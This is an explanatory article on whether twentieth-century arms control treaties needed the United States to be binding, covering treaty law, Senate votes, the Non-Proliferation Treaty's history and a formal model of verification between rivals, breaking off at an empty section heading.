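# Arms control treaties of the twentieth century and whether they needed the United States to be binding

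## What makes an arms control treaty binding

Arms control treaties are written agreements in which states limit, ban or monitor particular weapons. Governments concluded dozens of them in the twentieth century, covering subjects including battleships, poison gas, nuclear tests, missiles and landmines. The United States led the negotiation of many, joined some only decades later, and refused to join or left several others. Lawyers, diplomats and political scientists disagree about whether the treaties needed American participation to bind anyone, partly because they use the word "binding" for different things.

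The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated two treaties of the 1990s that differed on whether they needed the United States to take effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical arms and requires their destruction, was to take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, according to the text in the US State Department's *Article XXI Entry into Force*. The 65th ratification had already set that date as 29 April 1997 when the US Senate approved the convention on 24 April. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, cannot take effect until 44 listed states, including the United States, have ratified it. CTBTO (2026), the body in Vienna that prepares for the treaty to take effect, counted 179 ratifications in July 2026, but nine of the 44 listed states had still not ratified: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea,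 Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

### From signature to entry into force

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the rules on how treaties work. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so conventions and protocols count as treaties too. The United States signed the convention in 1970 and never ratified it, but American officials accept much of it as a statement of existing law.

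A state first signs a treaty, which records its agreement on the wording but normally leaves it free to stay out. It gives its final consent later, by ratifying the treaty. Each government follows its own constitution to do this and then submits an instrument of ratification. A state that missed the signing period can accede instead, with the same effect. The treaty enters into force once states have met the conditions in its text. For a treaty between two countries, an exchange of instruments is usually enough. Treaties among many countries set a number of ratifications, a list of required states, or both. The Vienna Convention reserves the word "party" for a state that has consented and for which the treaty is in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty therefore has no parties yet in this strict sense, because many states have ratified it but it is not in force.

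A treaty's depositary keeps the original text, receives the ratifications and notifies the other states. The Arms Control Association notes that ratifications of the test ban go to the UN Secretary-General, who has no say in whether the treaty takes effect. During the Cold War, negotiators often made the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom joint depositaries and also required all three to ratify before the treaty could take effect, so any of them could block it by not ratifying. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, needed ratification by those three and forty other states.

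A state can also try to limit or alter its obligations under a treaty by attaching a statement called a reservation. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of treaties prepared for the US Congress, describes the one that President Nixon requested for the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. Under this reservation, the ban would no longer bind the United States toward an enemy if that enemy or any of its allies broke it. A reservation like this turns a ban on using gas into a promise not to use it first. The Chemical Weapons Convention prevents this by barring reservations to its articles.

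Most arms control treaties since the 1960s also let parties withdraw. The test ban's clause, which *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) quotes, lets a party leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized its supreme interests". The party itself decides whether they have, so even a treaty of unlimited duration binds a state determined to leave for only a few months. The NPT has a similar clause with three months' notice, as Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* (2026) explains, and Iran has been considering whether to use it since American and Israeli strikes on the country. In late November 2026 the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee said that members could pass a withdrawal law quickly if the leadership chose to leave. The foreign ministry said the government had not decided to do so, according to Vestnik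 Kavkaza's *Iran Is Ready to Leave the NPT, Parliament Says* (2026).

Withdrawing a ratification before a treaty enters into force is a different and rarer step, which Russia took with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023. A post on the Arms Control Law blog, *Palestine's withdrawal of its instrument of accession to the CWC (Part 2)*, found only a few precedents, all involving treaties that had not yet entered into force for any state.

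### What outsiders owe

The basic rule, set out in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, is that a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state consents. The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines, therefore does not legally bind the United States, which never signed it.

Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. In November 2026 Iran's envoy to the test ban organisation, Reza Najafi, said that President Trump's remarks in favour of renewed nuclear testing violated this duty, the Iranian outlet Mehr News Agency reported in *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites*. The charge is weak as it stands, because Article 18 concerns acts, and remarks in favour of testing fall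 short of a test. Whether the United States still has this duty is also disputed. The first Trump administration declined to seek ratification of the test ban treaty, but the United States has not formally renounced its signature, as it did in 2019 with the later Arms Trade Treaty.

A treaty's rules can also bind states outside the treaty by becoming customary international law, as Article 38 of the Vienna Convention allows. This takes a general practice among states and a belief that the law requires it. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice looked for practice that was extensive and virtually uniform, including the practice of states whose interests the rule specially affects. This test gives extra weight to what a large military power does. The United States is a specially affected state on nuclear testing, so its refusal to accept a legal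 ban counts against any claim that custom already bans testing. A state can also avoid being bound by a customary rule if it objects persistently while the rule is forming.

The ban on using poison gas is the clearest success for customary law, since lawyers widely accept that it now applies to every state. Even supporters of the nuclear test ban treaty don't regard the halt in testing as binding in this way. A declaration drafted for the CTBT Article XIV Conference (2025), a meeting held to promote the treaty's entry into force, urged states to maintain their voluntary moratoria but stressed that these lack the treaty's permanent and legally binding effect.

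### The Senate's two-thirds rule

The U.S. Constitution lets the President make treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur". According to the Congressional Research Service, the President chooses when to submit a signed treaty to the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee then reports it to the full Senate or can leave it pending for decades. Senators can add reservations and other conditions by simple majority, but approving the treaty as a whole takes two-thirds. The President, not the Senate, then ratifies the treaty by signing the instrument of ratification, and can still decline if the Senate's conditions are unacceptable.

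If all hundred senators vote, a treaty needs 67 in favour, so 34 can block it. Agreements with Moscow used to pass easily. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, passed by 93 to 5 in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), on long-range nuclear weapons, passed by 93 to 6, according to the US Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992). The Chemical Weapons Convention passed more narrowly, with seven votes to spare. All 45 Democrats but only 29 of the 55 Republicans supported it, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997).

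The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in October 1999. The vote was mostly along party lines, with 48 in favour and 51 against, leaving the treaty 19 votes short, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that it is one of only 22 treaties the Senate has ever voted down. Opponents argued that it would make the American arsenal harder to maintain and that other states could cheat without detection. Just before the vote, Senator Joseph Biden warned that the real issue was the end of arms control as a system, according to the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999).

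Worry about cheating had delayed treaties before. In 1974 and 1976, the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting the size of underground nuclear explosions, but the US Senate approved them only after the two governments agreed on verification protocols in 1990.

Presidents have sometimes bypassed the two-thirds rule. Congress approved the 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers, through a joint resolution requiring only a majority in each house. The 1963 agreement on a hotline between Washington and Moscow needed no vote in Congress. Some European security measures of the 1980s were only "politically binding", meaning that governments publicly promised to follow them, and intended to, but did not accept them as law.

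### Legal force, compliance and enforcement

The word "binding" has three senses that matter here. *Legal force* means that the treaty is in effect as law for the states that have joined it. *Compliance* means that states behave as the treaty requires, for whatever reason, including habit, expense or lack of interest in the weapon. *Enforcement* means that somebody detects violators and penalizes them.

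Legal force, compliance and enforcement do not go together in the case of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty has no legal force anywhere, but compliance is close to complete. CTBTO counts ten occasions of testing since the treaty opened for signature in 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before, and only North Korea has tested this century. Enforcement is only partly in place. More than 90 percent of the planned 337 monitoring facilities are running, and they detected every test that North Korea declared, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. The UN Security Council punished North Korea with sanctions imposed outside the treaty.

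The compliance figures cover only known tests. President Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting others, which both deny, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, Associated Press, 2026). The figures also do not prove that the treaty caused the restraint, since the United States had already stopped testing in 1992. The restraint may not last. The United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, though the United States had not done so by September 2026.

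### Twelve treaties compared

The table lists the terms and fate of twelve major treaties. "National technical means" are a state's own satellites, sensors and other ways of gathering intelligence without entering the other side's territory. "Safeguards" are the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons.

| Treaty and date of signature | Who had to ratify for it to start | US status and Senate vote | Means of verification | Status in December 2026 |
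|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | All five signatories: United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | Ratified; 74–1 | None beyond exchange of data on ships | Ended in 1936 |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | No set number; each state joined by its own ratification | Ratified in 1975; 90–0 | None | In force |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom | Ratified; 80–19 | None in the text; national technical means in practice | In force |
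| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Five states, including the same three | Ratified; 88–0 | Visits to bases on the Moon and other bodies; none for orbit | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The same three and 40 others | Ratified in 1970; 83–15 | IAEA safeguards in states without nuclear weapons | In force; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 22 states, including the same three | Ratified in 1975; 90–0 | None; complaints go to the UN Security Council | In force |
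| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Ratified; 88–2; withdrew in 2002 | National technical means | Ended in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | United States, Soviet Union | Ratified; 93–5; withdrew in 2019 | National technical means; on-site inspections until 2001 | Ended in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | United States, Soviet Union; then Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine in the Soviet place | Ratified; 93–6 | National technical means, data exchange, on-site inspections | Expired in 2009 |
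| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any 65 states | Ratified in 1997; 74–26 | Declarations and international inspections | In force |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | All 44 listed states, including the United States | Signed; rejected 48–51 | Monitoring stations; inspections only after entry into force | Not in force; 35 of 44 have ratified |
| Ottawa Convention on landmines, 1997 | Any 40 states | Never signed; no vote | Parties' own annual reports; fact-finding missions | In force; Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left |

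Nine of the twelve treaties could not enter into force until the United States ratified them. The exceptions are the Geneva Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Ottawa Convention. Of the nine, the United States refused to ratify only the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is also the only one of the twelve that never entered into force.

The four treaties listed as ended in the last column were all agreements among a few powers, where one departure can end the treaty. Treaties open to every state have so far survived the departure of individual members. The United Nations lists 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and no single exit would end its legal force for the rest. But remaining in force makes a treaty binding in only one of the three senses, and several of the treaties still in force have little or no verification.

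### How much oversight treaties have

The gap is common well beyond these twelve. Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements since 1817, which the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes. In April 2026 a team at a two-day research event used 128 of its entries, from 1817 to 2021, to draw lessons for military AI. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted the agreements into four levels of oversight:

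- Verified compliance: an independent body has access rights and can confirm what states say they are doing.
- Demonstrated compliance: states report on themselves, and nobody checks the reports.
- Consultation: parties can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
- No oversight of any kind.

The bottom level was the largest, with nearly 40 percent of the agreements. The top level grew fastest at the end of the Cold War. States concluded 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 without a successor.

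These counts reflect what states wrote down, and they give a minor agreement the same weight as the NPT. The categories are also rough. Wan and colleagues define the top level by an independent inspecting body, yet their examples include the INF Treaty, where Americans and Soviets inspected each other, and the SALT agreements, which relied on national technical means and had no inspectors. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same event, separates such cases by scoring 31 agreements on six features, including the depth of inspectors' access and their independence from the parties. At the other end of the scale, a treaty without an oversight clause may still be monitored. The Limited Test Ban has no inspectorate, but both superpowers could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

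Even so, about two in five agreements included no means of detecting cheating. If those agreements restrained anyone, the restraint came from something other than their own provisions, and there are four main views of what that was. The first is that it came from American leadership. In this view, the United States pays for inspections and punishes violators as a hegemon, a state that uses unmatched material power to create and maintain international order. The second is that it came from reciprocity between rivals, who keep their promises because each can watch the other and respond to cheating by dropping its own restraint. Supporters of the landmine ban argue that a large enough group of states can establish a norm, a shared standard of acceptable conduct, without the United States and sometimes against its wishes. Sceptics argue that governments give up only the weapons they can do without,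 so treaties bind very little whether or not the United States joins.

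## The case that US leadership makes treaties bind

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the strongest case for the view that American power makes arms control treaties bind. The United States helped write the treaty, spent decades recruiting members and led the campaign to make it permanent. By May 2026 the treaty had 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

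### The bargain and its drafting

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China qualify, and any other state that joins must do so without nuclear weapons.

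Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the five nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states make them. Article II bars the other parties from acquiring them. Article III requires those other parties to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities and forbids exports of nuclear material to them unless safeguards apply. In return, Article IV recognises a right to civilian nuclear energy and commits parties to share the technology. Article VI commits all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and nuclear disarmament.

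The promises made in return were weak. In *What History Can Teach*, an essay on Cold War arms control, Cameron (2020) notes that Article VI obliges states to pursue negotiations but not to conclude any, and sets no specific cuts. He also cites research on the promise of technology by the political scientist Dane Swango, which found that members could keep working with states outside the treaty and that Washington was wary of cutting off important holdouts such as Brazil. Something else must have brought states in, and Matthew Harries, whom Cameron also cites, thinks it was security. In his view, enough states valued the assurance that others would stay non-nuclear more than they valued progress on disarmament. The leadership view gives most of the credit to American effort.

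The United States negotiated the treaty's text with the Soviet Union. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, persuaded American officials that even a poor country could build the bomb, while Moscow worried particularly about West Germany. The main obstacle to a joint text was an American plan for a multilateral force, a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries, which would have given West Germany a role in the alliance's nuclear operations. In the second half of 1966 both sides made concessions. Washington quietly let the plan lapse, and West Germany got a permanent seat on a NATO committee for nuclear planning. Moscow stopped asking for wording that would outlaw NATO's existing practice of training allied crews to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime.

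The UN General Assembly endorsed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the American Society of International Law's reprint, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). France, India and Brazil abstained and Cuba voted against, according to the country list the IAEA published that year.

According to the IAEA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970), the treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, after its three depositary governments (the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union) and forty other signatories had ratified it, as Article IX required. Its legal force therefore depended on US ratification, but only because the drafters chose that condition, and it depended equally on British and Soviet ratification. The United States can also veto amendments, because Article VIII requires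 approval by a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's board.

### Gibbons's argument

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed only 43 ratifications to enter into force, but nearly every other state later joined. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, the American political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2022) attributes this to decades of painstaking work by the US government. The United States had a greater strategic interest than most states in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and it had the diplomats, money and military power to act on that interest.

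Washington did not have to work equally hard everywhere. Gibbons ranks states by how embedded they are in the US-led order, which Sukin (2023), in a review of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, describes as how closely a state's preferences and values align with American ones. The scale has four levels: high, moderate, weak and antagonistic. Gibbons also sorts American methods into four tools, and Shaw (2022), in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, gives examples of each:

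- Low-cost diplomacy, such as messages from US embassies.
- High-cost diplomacy, such as direct requests from one national leader to another.
- Positive inducements, such as help with civilian nuclear power.
- Coercion, such as threats to withhold other aid.

The theory predicts that highly embedded states will join fairly quickly, with little diplomatic effort. States in the middle will need a leader's personal attention or a reward. Antagonistic states will face coercion, which often fails.

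This argument risks being circular, because if embeddedness means sharing American preferences, it is hardly surprising that embedded states share the American preference on nuclear weapons. The prediction about how much Washington had to do to bring each state in is more informative, because historians can check it. Gibbons did so for eleven decisions, using archives and interviews with officials. Japan, Indonesia and Egypt each decided whether to join, whether to support a permanent extension in 1995, and whether to accept the Additional Protocol, a late-1990s agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. The other two were Cuba's decision to join and South Africa's position in 1995. She compared her explanation with three others, based on the state's own security, the fairness of the treaty, and domestic economic interests.

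In *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), four scholars reviewed the book and Gibbons replied. Much of their disagreement is about what happened in particular countries.

### How four countries joined

Japan was the most embedded country in the study, so diplomacy that took little effort should have been enough. Yet Japan signed the treaty in 1970 and ratified it only in 1976. Nicholas Miller of Dartmouth College points out in the roundtable that the United States and Canada implied that staying out would put Japan's supplies of nuclear technology at risk. Gibbons thinks Japan might have joined sooner if President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had shown more direct interest. Her view fits her wider claim that the treaty weakens when Washington neglects it, but it rests on a guess about what a firmer request would have achieved.

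Indonesia, a leader of the Non-Aligned Movement of states outside the Cold War blocs, ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1979. Miller concludes from Gibbons's chapter that American pressure was central to the decision. Gibbons considers it plausible that Indonesia would have ratified years earlier if Nixon, who had close relations with its government, had made a strong request.

Egypt is a better test of the rival explanations. It ratified the NPT in 1981 while its neighbour Israel remained outside, which is hard to explain if states join only when their adversaries do. Closer relations with Washington fit the timing better, but they were not the whole reason. In the chapter *Slow but Successful US Promotion of the NPT*, Gibbons (2022) accepts that domestic economic interests fit parts of both the Egyptian and the Japanese cases. American influence over Egypt also had limits,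 since Egypt has long refused the Additional Protocol.

Cuba is the most disputed case. It stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than three decades, although its patron, the Soviet Union, had helped write it. In May 2002 John Bolton, a senior State Department official, accused Cuba of having a biological weapons programme, while the United States was making similar charges against Iraq. In September Cuba announced that it would join the treaty. Gibbons concludes that its leaders feared an attack.

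Tom Sauer of the University of Antwerp objects that Gibbons's source gives another reason, that energy shortages had led Cuba to explore nuclear power. He adds that an American scientific commission visited Cuba in October 2002 and found no biological weapons programme, so Cuba's leaders probably knew that Washington had no basis for an attack. Gibbons replies that the lack of such evidence did not save Iraq from invasion. She also notes that Cuba joined several agreements at once, gave up a right to avoid inspections, and held civil defence drills in the following months. Governments rarely admit to giving in to an adversary, so documentary proof is unlikely to appear. The sequence of events supports Gibbons's account, but the evidence is circumstantial, and her own theory treats successful coercion of an antagonistic state as the exception.

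### The 1995 extension

Article X of the treaty called for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of parties would decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The United States wanted it to continue indefinitely. Many non-nuclear states saw the decision as their best chance to get something in return from the five nuclear powers.

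The American negotiator Thomas Graham toured the world's capitals to win support. According to Shaw, he did so partly to commit governments to a position in advance, because their ambassadors at the United Nations normally had wide discretion. Indonesia wanted the United States to agree to a test ban and pressed for disarmament and security guarantees for states without nuclear weapons. Egypt made demands about a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

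South Africa's position was important because it was a prominent non-aligned state that had built nuclear weapons and then given them up. In Gibbons's account, American officials persuaded it not to support Indonesia's demands, which split the Non-Aligned Movement. On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a formal vote, on the ground that a majority supported extension, according to the decision text reproduced by America's Best History. Gibbons finds that the non-nuclear states received no legally binding commitments in exchange.

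The 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest case of American effort changing a treaty's legal force, because it made a 25-year agreement permanent. Both options in Article X would have kept the treaty in force for a time, however, so the American campaign did not save it from immediate expiry. The United States also succeeded without persuading every state. Sauer counts Indonesia and Egypt in 1995 as failures of American persuasion, along with Egypt's refusal of the Additional Protocol. With Cuba in doubt, that leaves seven of Gibbons's eleven cases as clear successes.

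### Threats, allies and the Soviet Union

Gibbons presents coercion as rare, but Miller thinks much of what Gibbons calls diplomacy was coercion, including hints to Japan about nuclear supplies and threats to Egypt and South Africa. Even a personal appeal from an American president can carry an unspoken warning that relations will suffer. Gibbons largely accepts the point. She writes in the roundtable that if she rebuilt her categories, she might separate public coercion, which Washington reserves for weakly embedded or antagonistic states, from private coercion, which it also uses on friends.

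That change preserves the claim that American influence brought states in, but it weakens the prediction that close partners need only gentle persuasion. In another of Sukin's examples, the United States threatened in the 1970s to withdraw military support from South Korea, a valuable ally, and this probably helped bring the country into the treaty.

Michal Onderco of Erasmus University Rotterdam thinks the book understates the role of other governments. European states, often acting through the European Union, helped persuade countries to join and to accept the 1995 extension, and they pressed Ukraine to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory after the Soviet collapse. Gibbons agrees that she could have emphasized this more. Onderco also notes that most of her documents come from American archives. This could bias the findings, because American files contain detailed records of what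 American officials did and much less about what other governments told each other. Sukin adds that Mexico and other non-nuclear states made the bargain more attractive to countries like themselves.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman raised a different challenge in 2015, arguing that the two superpowers ran the system together and that their coordination was critical to bringing in the Soviet Union's allies. The drafting history supports them, since the treaty became possible only when each superpower gave up something it wanted in Europe. But Miller thinks Gibbons shows that Washington generally took the lead, especially in strengthening the rules later. Moscow also did not bring in all its friends. Cuba was an exception, and according to Shaw, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said in the late 1960s that Cuba's participation did not concern the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman's account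 better explains the treaty's origins, while Gibbons's explains more of what happened after the Cold War.

In her reply to Onderco, Gibbons concedes that the system needs a powerful backer that can recruit members, adapt the rules and enforce them, but that this need not be the United States. So far the United States has been the power most willing to do this, and Gibbons sees China taking no significant steps to support the system. Campbell Craig, who introduces the roundtable, warns that a world of several great powers may have no hegemon. Whether the treaty would then fail is unknown, because it has always had a leader.

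### The timing of membership

France and China are difficult cases for the leadership view. Both had tested nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off, so they could join without giving them up, but neither did so until 1992. The treaty was therefore in force for 22 years without two of its five nuclear-weapon states. China's absence is easy to explain, since in the 1960s it had supported the spread of nuclear weapons as a limit on American power. But France was an American ally, and under the leadership view we would expect a close ally to join early. Even West Germany, which depended on American protection, did not ratify until 1975.

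South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and Ukraine in 1994. The end of the Cold War fits these dates better than any particular American campaign does. A defender of the leadership view can reply that American influence was at its height in the same years. Both explanations predict a surge of new members in the early 1990s, so we can't tell from the dates alone which is right.

### The 2026 review conference

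The parties meet every five years to review the treaty and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail to do so. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported that the United States and Iran had clashed from the opening day, which came two months after American and Israeli air strikes began a war with Iran.

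The final draft at the 2026 NPT Review Conference included a statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no possible compromise and did not submit the document for adoption.

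The United States also tried to remove language supporting the nuclear test ban treaty, but most other states wanted the language and it stayed in. On the last day, the American delegation proposed saving the paragraphs on a stronger review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the proposal, but Russia and China opposed it and it failed.

This was a weaker performance than in 1995, but extending the treaty required only a majority, whereas a final document requires consensus, so a single state can block it. Russia did so in 2022 over its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and the United States itself did so in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

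Observers disagree about the main cause of the latest failure. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) attributes it to a deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious talk about disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball's reporting supports both readings. The Iran paragraph was the immediate problem, but the five had already worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Their cooperation resembles the joint management that Coe and Vaynman describe, even though relations among the five were poor.

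None of this changed the treaty's legal force. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said afterwards that its commitments and obligations remain. The failure is better evidence for Gibbons's narrower warning that members will find it harder to adapt the system as American influence declines. American use of force may also have made persuasion harder. In *A World Rearmed* (2026), Mely Caballero-Anthony of RSIS argues that the attacks on Iran strengthened the belief that giving up nuclear weapons does not guarantee security.

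### Membership and restraint

Gibbons's theory explains why states join the treaty, not why they forgo nuclear weapons. Joining does create a legal duty not to build the bomb and to accept inspections, and Miller cites several statistical studies which find that the treaty reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. But a government that had already decided against the bomb could give up little by joining, and recruiting it would not prevent a weapon from being built.

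In several countries, nuclear restraint and treaty membership came at different times. South Africa built nuclear weapons despite American pressure, and joined the treaty only after its government had decided to give them up and had dismantled them. As Cameron explains, Washington agreed in 1963 to keep a large force in West Germany more or less permanently, and any step towards a West German bomb would have put that pledge at risk. American power probably did restrain West Germany, seven years before the treaty entered into force, though historians still dispute how much the country wanted nuclear weapons. South Korea is a stronger example of restraint and membership coming together, because American threats helped end its weapons programme and bring it into the treaty.

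American leadership has done least for the disarmament obligation in Article VI of the NPT, which applies to the United States itself. None of the five nuclear powers can credibly claim to be meeting that obligation, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement by non-governmental groups. Gibbons found little evidence that disarmament promises had persuaded states to join in the past. She still recommends more progress on disarmament, because frustration has grown and the United States will have less power to overcome it.

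Sauer questions whether the system succeeded at all. Five states had nuclear weapons when the treaty opened for signature, or six if Israel already did, and nine have them now. Gibbons instead emphasises that more than 30 states pursued nuclear weapons in some form and only nine have them. Neither comparison isolates the treaty's effect, since governments can abandon a weapons programme for many reasons.

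Of the four newcomers, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal. The increase therefore mostly reflects a failure to recruit the states that most wanted the bomb, and Washington sometimes chose not to press them. Sauer cites the historian Avner Cohen's account of a 1969 understanding in which Nixon stopped urging Israel to sign and Israel promised not to test or declare its weapons. American pressure on Pakistan ended after the Soviet Union invaded neighbouring Afghanistan in 1979.

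## The case that mutual checking between rivals makes treaties bind

The United States could use rewards and threats to press weaker states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could not press the Soviet Union this way, yet from 1963 the two governments signed a series of agreements restraining their own nuclear weapons, and they kept most of the terms. On the reciprocity view, they did so out of self-interest, because if either side had been caught cheating, the other would have stopped restraining itself.

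On this view, a treaty needs the United States only when it covers American weapons, and then it needs America's rivals just as much. Other rivals can check each other without American involvement. In 1988, for example, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who had earlier described the non-proliferation system as a joint project of the superpowers, put the reciprocity argument into mathematical form in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). Arms races are expensive, and rivals could save money by agreeing to the same balance of power without the weapons. The usual explanation for why they seldom do so is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect. But an inspector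 who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. A workable deal must therefore reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack.

### The condition for a deal without inspections

In the model, two states bargain over a set of disputes in each period. One, the builder, can secretly try to acquire new weapons. The other, the watcher, looks for signs of this and can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming itself. Under a deal, the watcher gives the builder better terms in their disputes in return for restraint, and withdraws them if it catches the builder cheating. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that similar results hold when each state can both build and watch.

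Suppose the builder admits no inspectors, so that the watcher relies on its own spies and sensors. A deal is then possible if, and only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

- δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. At 0.95, a benefit next period is worth 95 percent of the same benefit now.
- λ is the chance that one period's effort to build the weapon succeeds.
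- τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not succeeded.
- S is the surplus, meaning how much better off the two states are in total with the deal than without it.
- k is what one period's effort costs the builder.
- W is the value the builder can expect from then on if it gets the weapon.
- V is the value it can expect if the watcher catches it and ends the deal.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the gain from success, minus the cost of trying. The left side is what the builder risks losing. The watcher can offer a reward of at most S, since anything larger would leave it worse off than having no deal. The builder loses this reward if its effort succeeds, because in the model everyone then sees the new weapon, or if the effort fails but the watcher detects it. The bracketed expression on the left adds the chances of these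 two outcomes.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and describe no real treaty. Let δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05, S = 0.5 and W − V = 3. The right side is then 0.95 × 0.1 × 3 − 0.05 = 0.235. If the watcher has a 20 percent chance of detecting an effort, the left side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) × 0.5 = 0.133. The temptation is larger than the risk, so no deal is possible. With a 60 percent chance of detection, the left side rises to 0.304 and the deal holds. The threshold is a detection chance of about 44 percent.

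Detection can therefore deter cheating even when it is far from certain. How likely it must be depends on the weapon. If the gain from cheating falls from 3 to 2 and the other numbers stay the same, a detection chance of about 0.22 is enough. If the chance of building the weapon in one period rises from 10 to 15 percent, the threshold climbs to about 0.76. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less scrutiny than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when the other side has none. They also expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar military value, because ships are large and look different from civilian vessels.

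### The security requirement

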